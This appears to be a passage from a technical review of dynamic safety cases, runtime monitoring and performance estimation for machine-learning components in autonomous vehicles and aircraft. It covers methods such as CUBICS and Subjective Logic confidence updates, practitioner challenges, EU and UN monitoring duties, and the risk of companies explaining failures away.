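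An operator can also limit the share of the fleet that runs any one version, but several versions may fail in the same condition. Suppose a city can cope with 200 stranded cars, and a fleet of 1,000 is split equally among five versions. If three of the versions fail in low sun, 600 cars could stop together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which deals with groups of AI systems that check decisions, recommends tracking how much of the group supports the same wrong answer instead of counting different suppliers or prompts. For a fleet, the equivalent would be to test every version in each important condition and limit the share of the fleet that fails in any one condition.

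Staggered updates create diversity for a while, because part of the fleet is still running the old version. An operator could keep a small group on that version for longer, but not when the update corrects a known danger such as passing stopped school buses.

Operators can also divide the services that vehicles share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* identifies segmentation and the use of different models as ways to stop failures from spreading through a fleet and to limit their size. For driverless taxis, this might mean reserving some remote workers for each city, so that a blackout in San Francisco would not delay replies to cars in Phoenix. But San Francisco could then borrow fewer workers from elsewhere. A shared pool with a guaranteed minimum for each city seems a reasonable compromise.

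San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and service area. They also want regulators to have companies test those plans with the city, on the road if necessary. For example, a company could cut off remote help to 50 empty cars at night and count how many stop in a traffic lane.

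## Keeping the safety argument current during operation, from 2018

If 30 of those 50 empty cars stopped in a traffic lane, the company could no longer claim that its fleet copes safely without remote help. But an assurance case written before launch would still contain that claim until somebody changed it. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which results from operation continually strengthen or weaken support for particular claims.

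### An argument with gaps to fill later

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) describes a method that lets software complete part of its own assurance case. The method is for systems that change their own settings, whether or not they use machine learning. One example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the ocean. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors over that distance. If it can't find suitable settings within two seconds of a change in a sensor, it must stop.

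Before the mission, engineers use a model of the controller to prove that the vehicle will always stop when it should, and they put the proof in the assurance case. They can't prove the other requirements in advance because the sensors may slow down or fail, so they leave marked gaps in the case for evidence that those requirements are met.

In the example, the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second with two sensors on, each taking four measurements a second. When one sensor slows to one measurement a second, the vehicle can take only about 18 measurements in 10 metres, too few to meet the first requirement. The controller compares 147 combinations of speed and active sensors, switches to a different pair and increases the speed to 3.2 metres per second. The controller then fills the gaps in the case with the calculations behind this choice, and stores every version so that auditors can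 check what justified an earlier setting.

The software can do this because the requirements depend on quantities it can measure, such as the sensors' speed. This is harder for a runway detector, because the aircraft can't measure the detector's error rate during an approach. The error rate has to come from the records of many landings.

### From a hazard to a monitored assumption

In 2020, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, put separate claims about integration, monitoring and updates under the main claim about a system's safety. The York guidance, AMLAS, followed a year later from largely the same group. With invented figures, its argument for the runway detector could go like this:

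1. The hazard is that the aircraft follows a wrong position estimate and lands beside the runway.
2. To control this hazard, the detector has to draw a box around the whole runway whenever the aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the threshold.
3. Engineers turn this into a requirement they can test, which is that at least 95% of boxes contain the whole runway in clear daylight. The rest of the landing system has to tolerate the other 5%.
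4. They run the complete landing system through a set of scenarios, such as low sun or a parallel taxiway, and check that the aircraft always lands safely or abandons the approach.
5. They list the assumptions behind these results, such as daylight, the type of camera and the 5% limit on errors, and decide how to monitor each one.

For the fourth step, engineers also have to justify their choice of scenarios and, if they use a simulator, show that it represents the real aircraft well enough. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often handle sensor noise badly.

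The guidance also requires a log of erroneous behaviour, which lists the wrong inputs and outputs that engineers predict. The system must detect these and respond to them. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight could measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark.

### When an assumption fails

A failed assumption weakens only the claims that depend on it. The table gives four invented examples for the runway detector.

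| What happens | Claim that loses support | Who acts | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog covers the runway during an approach | None, if the aircraft responds as planned | The landing system, then the pilots | Within seconds |
| New camera software changes the colours in the images | The integration tests apply to this aircraft | The airline's engineers | Before the next flight |
| Pilots have to take over on 6% of approaches instead of 1% | The response to errors is safe enough | The aircraft maker and the airline | Within days |
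| Boxes miss part of the runway on 8% of landings instead of 5% | The detector meets its requirement | The maker, for every aircraft | The same day |

More frequent takeovers weaken the safety argument, even if the pilots have handled every one safely. If one takeover in 10,000 leads to an accident, the risk from takeovers rises from one accident per million approaches to six. Fog does not weaken the argument, because the argument already accounts for it.

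The last failure is the most serious because it affects every claim above the requirement on every aircraft. It also takes time to detect. The kind of sequential test described earlier, with a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, would need about 570 landings on average to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each land six times a day would detect it in about a day, if engineers can check the boxes against the recorded flight paths that quickly.

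Hawkins and colleagues require developers to reduce the risk from failed assumptions but let the developers set the deadlines. An assurance case should therefore specify who can switch the detector off across the fleet and how long that person has to decide.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. The operator can't freeze the version it tested, so its safety case needs a regular check for such changes.

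### Turning monitoring results into confidence

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, connects monitoring to an assurance case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and engineers attach it to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use these indicators to calculate confidence in a claim. They divide it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations that support the claim and s that contradict it,

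belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.001. During simulated driving, a monitor checked ten camera frames at a time and counted a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones.

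Adding these frames to the test results would hardly change the confidence. Even if five of ten frames were violations, belief would fall only from 0.956 to 0.954. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that immediately moves some belief to disbelief after a violation. Confidence then recovers slowly if there are no more violations.

The penalty makes the result a better alarm but a worse estimate of how often the detector fails. The method also needs to know which cones the detector missed. The simulator supplied this information, but nobody would have it straight away on a real road. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a monitor that doesn't need it. The monitor compares the inputs in use with the training data, estimates how likely the model is to be wrong, and passes that probability to a risk model that the system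 updates continuously. As with other methods that work without labels, the estimate depends on assumptions about how the data has changed.

### Estimating performance in each situation

A single performance figure for all conditions can hide a serious weakness in one of them. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) introduced a method that estimates a model's performance separately for each situation. Engineers define each situation as a combination of operating conditions, such as a rainy, windy night. Two options each for rain, wind and time of day give eight situations.

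The method counts successes and failures in each situation, using results from shadow running or from a model whose errors the rest of the system can contain. From r successes and s failures, it estimates

chance of success = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As results come in, the estimate approaches the observed success rate and the uncertainty shrinks. An overall figure then weights each situation by how often it occurs.

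The system cannot always identify its situation with certainty. If it calculates an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear air, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear air. This is a reasonable way to avoid discarding the result, but it makes the estimated failure rates for different situations closer together than the true rates. Suppose fog and clear air are equally common, the detector fails on 30% of foggy images and 5% of clear ones, and the system always gives the true situation a probability of 80%. The estimated failure rates would then approach 25% in fog and 10% in clear air, however much data the system collected.

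Herd and colleagues first tried the method in a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials. The estimates approached the true failure rates, and the uncertainty stayed larger for rare situations. The simulation did not test how well the method divides results between situations, because there was never any uncertainty about which situation the simulated system was in.

They then applied it to a modern object detector on a large public set of driving images. The table shows how well the detector found people.

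| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of finding a person | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

An engineer who saw only the first row would not know that the detector missed most people in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall estimate from CUBICS was also 65.3%, but its uncertainty was about 21 times larger than in the first row. The extra uncertainty came from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. For other objects, such as bicycles and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times larger.

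The images also included one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. A simple success rate would be 0%, but CUBICS estimated 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, so its estimate mostly reflects the 50% starting point. The starting point matters much less with more data. Changing it from 10% to 90% raised the estimate for people in fog at dawn or dusk from 21.7% to 28.3%, and moved the estimate for clear days by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

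Wrongly labelled situations are a bigger problem. Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into two harder situations, which made the detector look better there, especially where data was scarce. By their formula, moving 22 typical clear-day results (about one in 200) into foggy dawn or dusk would raise the estimate there from 25% to about 44%. The 22 results already there may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because several people can appear in the same image.

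CUBICS never discards old results, so its estimates can become out of date if the model's performance changes. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three options each would produce 59,049 situations, most with little or no data.

Many runtime monitors report only whether the system has broken a limit. Such a monitor can reject a runway image while the aircraft is still on approach, but it does not show how often the detector is wrong within the limits. CUBICS can estimate that, although it needs correct labels and many landings. An operator could use both, setting the monitor's limits based on the estimates from CUBICS. If the detector did badly at dusk, the operator could exclude dusk until engineers had improved the model or collected enough evidence that it was safe.

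### What practitioners find difficult

Companies often lack the labels and organised records that these methods need. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results and divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society.

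Participants had trouble detecting drift, the gradual change that makes a model less accurate. They asked how to tell when a model had become stale, and wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for action. The correct answers needed to check the model's outputs often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. When a service runs on many machines, its logs are scattered, so it is hard to reconstruct what the whole system was doing at a given moment.

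They also lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and were often unsure what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

The study is good evidence that practitioners lack methods they trust. It can't show how common or dangerous each problem is, because it relies on what participants chose to mention and on a collection of papers that grew from a few chosen by NIST's own experts. It also doesn't show that good methods are missing, and Rao and colleagues mention that useful research may already exist under other names. The study concentrates on generative AI, so some of the difficulties may be less severe for a narrow model such as a runway detector.

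Two literature reviews found similar gaps. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) examined 44 studies and found many designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic conditions. The proposed systems rarely connected monitoring results to the evidence that regulators require. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Only 14 were mainly about whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over time. These counts show where research is sparse, but not how good the existing work is.

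### Legal duties to monitor

The law requires some companies to monitor their systems, even though there are no agreed methods for doing so. Monitoring rules require a company to examine the data collected under recording rules and act on what it finds.

| Area | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the EU | The designer must collect and analyse reports of failures, and report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours | In force for aircraft in general; detailed specifications for AI proposed in November 2025 |
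| Cars under UN Regulation No. 157 | The maker must monitor safety incidents involving automated lane keeping, correct problems and report critical incidents | In force since January 2021 |
| High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Due from August 2026 under the Act as passed; postponement proposed in November 2025 |

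In its 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation, EASA asks developers to plan a continuous safety assessment, which uses operational data to check that the original safety assessment still holds. Dario and colleagues described the agency's standards for machine learning as still evolving in April 2026. For road vehicles, UL 4600 and the international specification ISO/PAS 8800 cover monitoring in more detail, but they are not laws.

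Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must also monitor it according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. Whether these duties apply to a given system at the end of 2026 depends on the outcome of the proposed postponement. Like the Act's logging duty, they do not apply directly to cars or aircraft.

Makers of medical devices have had comparable duties for longer. Mirto and colleagues note that EU law already requires them to monitor their devices on the market, whereas the FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft.

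All these rules leave companies considerable freedom to decide how much confidence monitoring results justify, and two makers could both comply while using very different thresholds. The reporting deadlines are also much too long to protect the next flight, so an operator needs its own, shorter deadlines for restricting a system.

### Explaining failures away

One objection to dynamic assurance cases is that people who can revise an argument at any time can make it fit whatever happens. Suppose the runway detector's boxes miss part of the runway on 8% of landings, when the limit is 5%. The maker could raise the limit to 10%, argue that the fallback makes the extra errors harmless, or decide that the worst landings were outside the intended conditions. Any of these changes might be reasonable, but a maker that makes another such change after every bad result will never have to admit that the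 case has failed.

Excluding conditions after seeing the results can also make a detector look better by chance. Suppose its true error rate is 5% in each of ten conditions, and the maker records 100 landings in each. Some conditions will look worse than others by luck. If the maker excludes the worst two, the measured error rate across the other eight will typically be about 4.3%, although the true rate there is still 5%.

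Fixed rules and complete records partly answer the objection. In Herd and Heinemann's method, a violation automatically lowers confidence, without anyone deciding whether it matters. They also suggest recording every decision so that auditors can see how the company handled violations. Calinescu and colleagues' method stores versions of the argument, which prevents a company from quietly replacing an old one.

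These safeguards work well when people add new evidence to an unchanged argument, but less well when people change the claims, the thresholds or the size of the penalty. At the NIST workshops, participants asked how far anyone can trust a company's own compliance monitoring. They also raised Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number itself.

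A company should therefore be able to add evidence automatically, but it should need independent approval to weaken a claim or relax a limit, just as it needed approval for the original case. Any restriction imposed after a limit was broken should stay in place until the company has that approval. If the company instead narrows the claim, for example by excluding dusk, it should test the new claim on landings made after the change.
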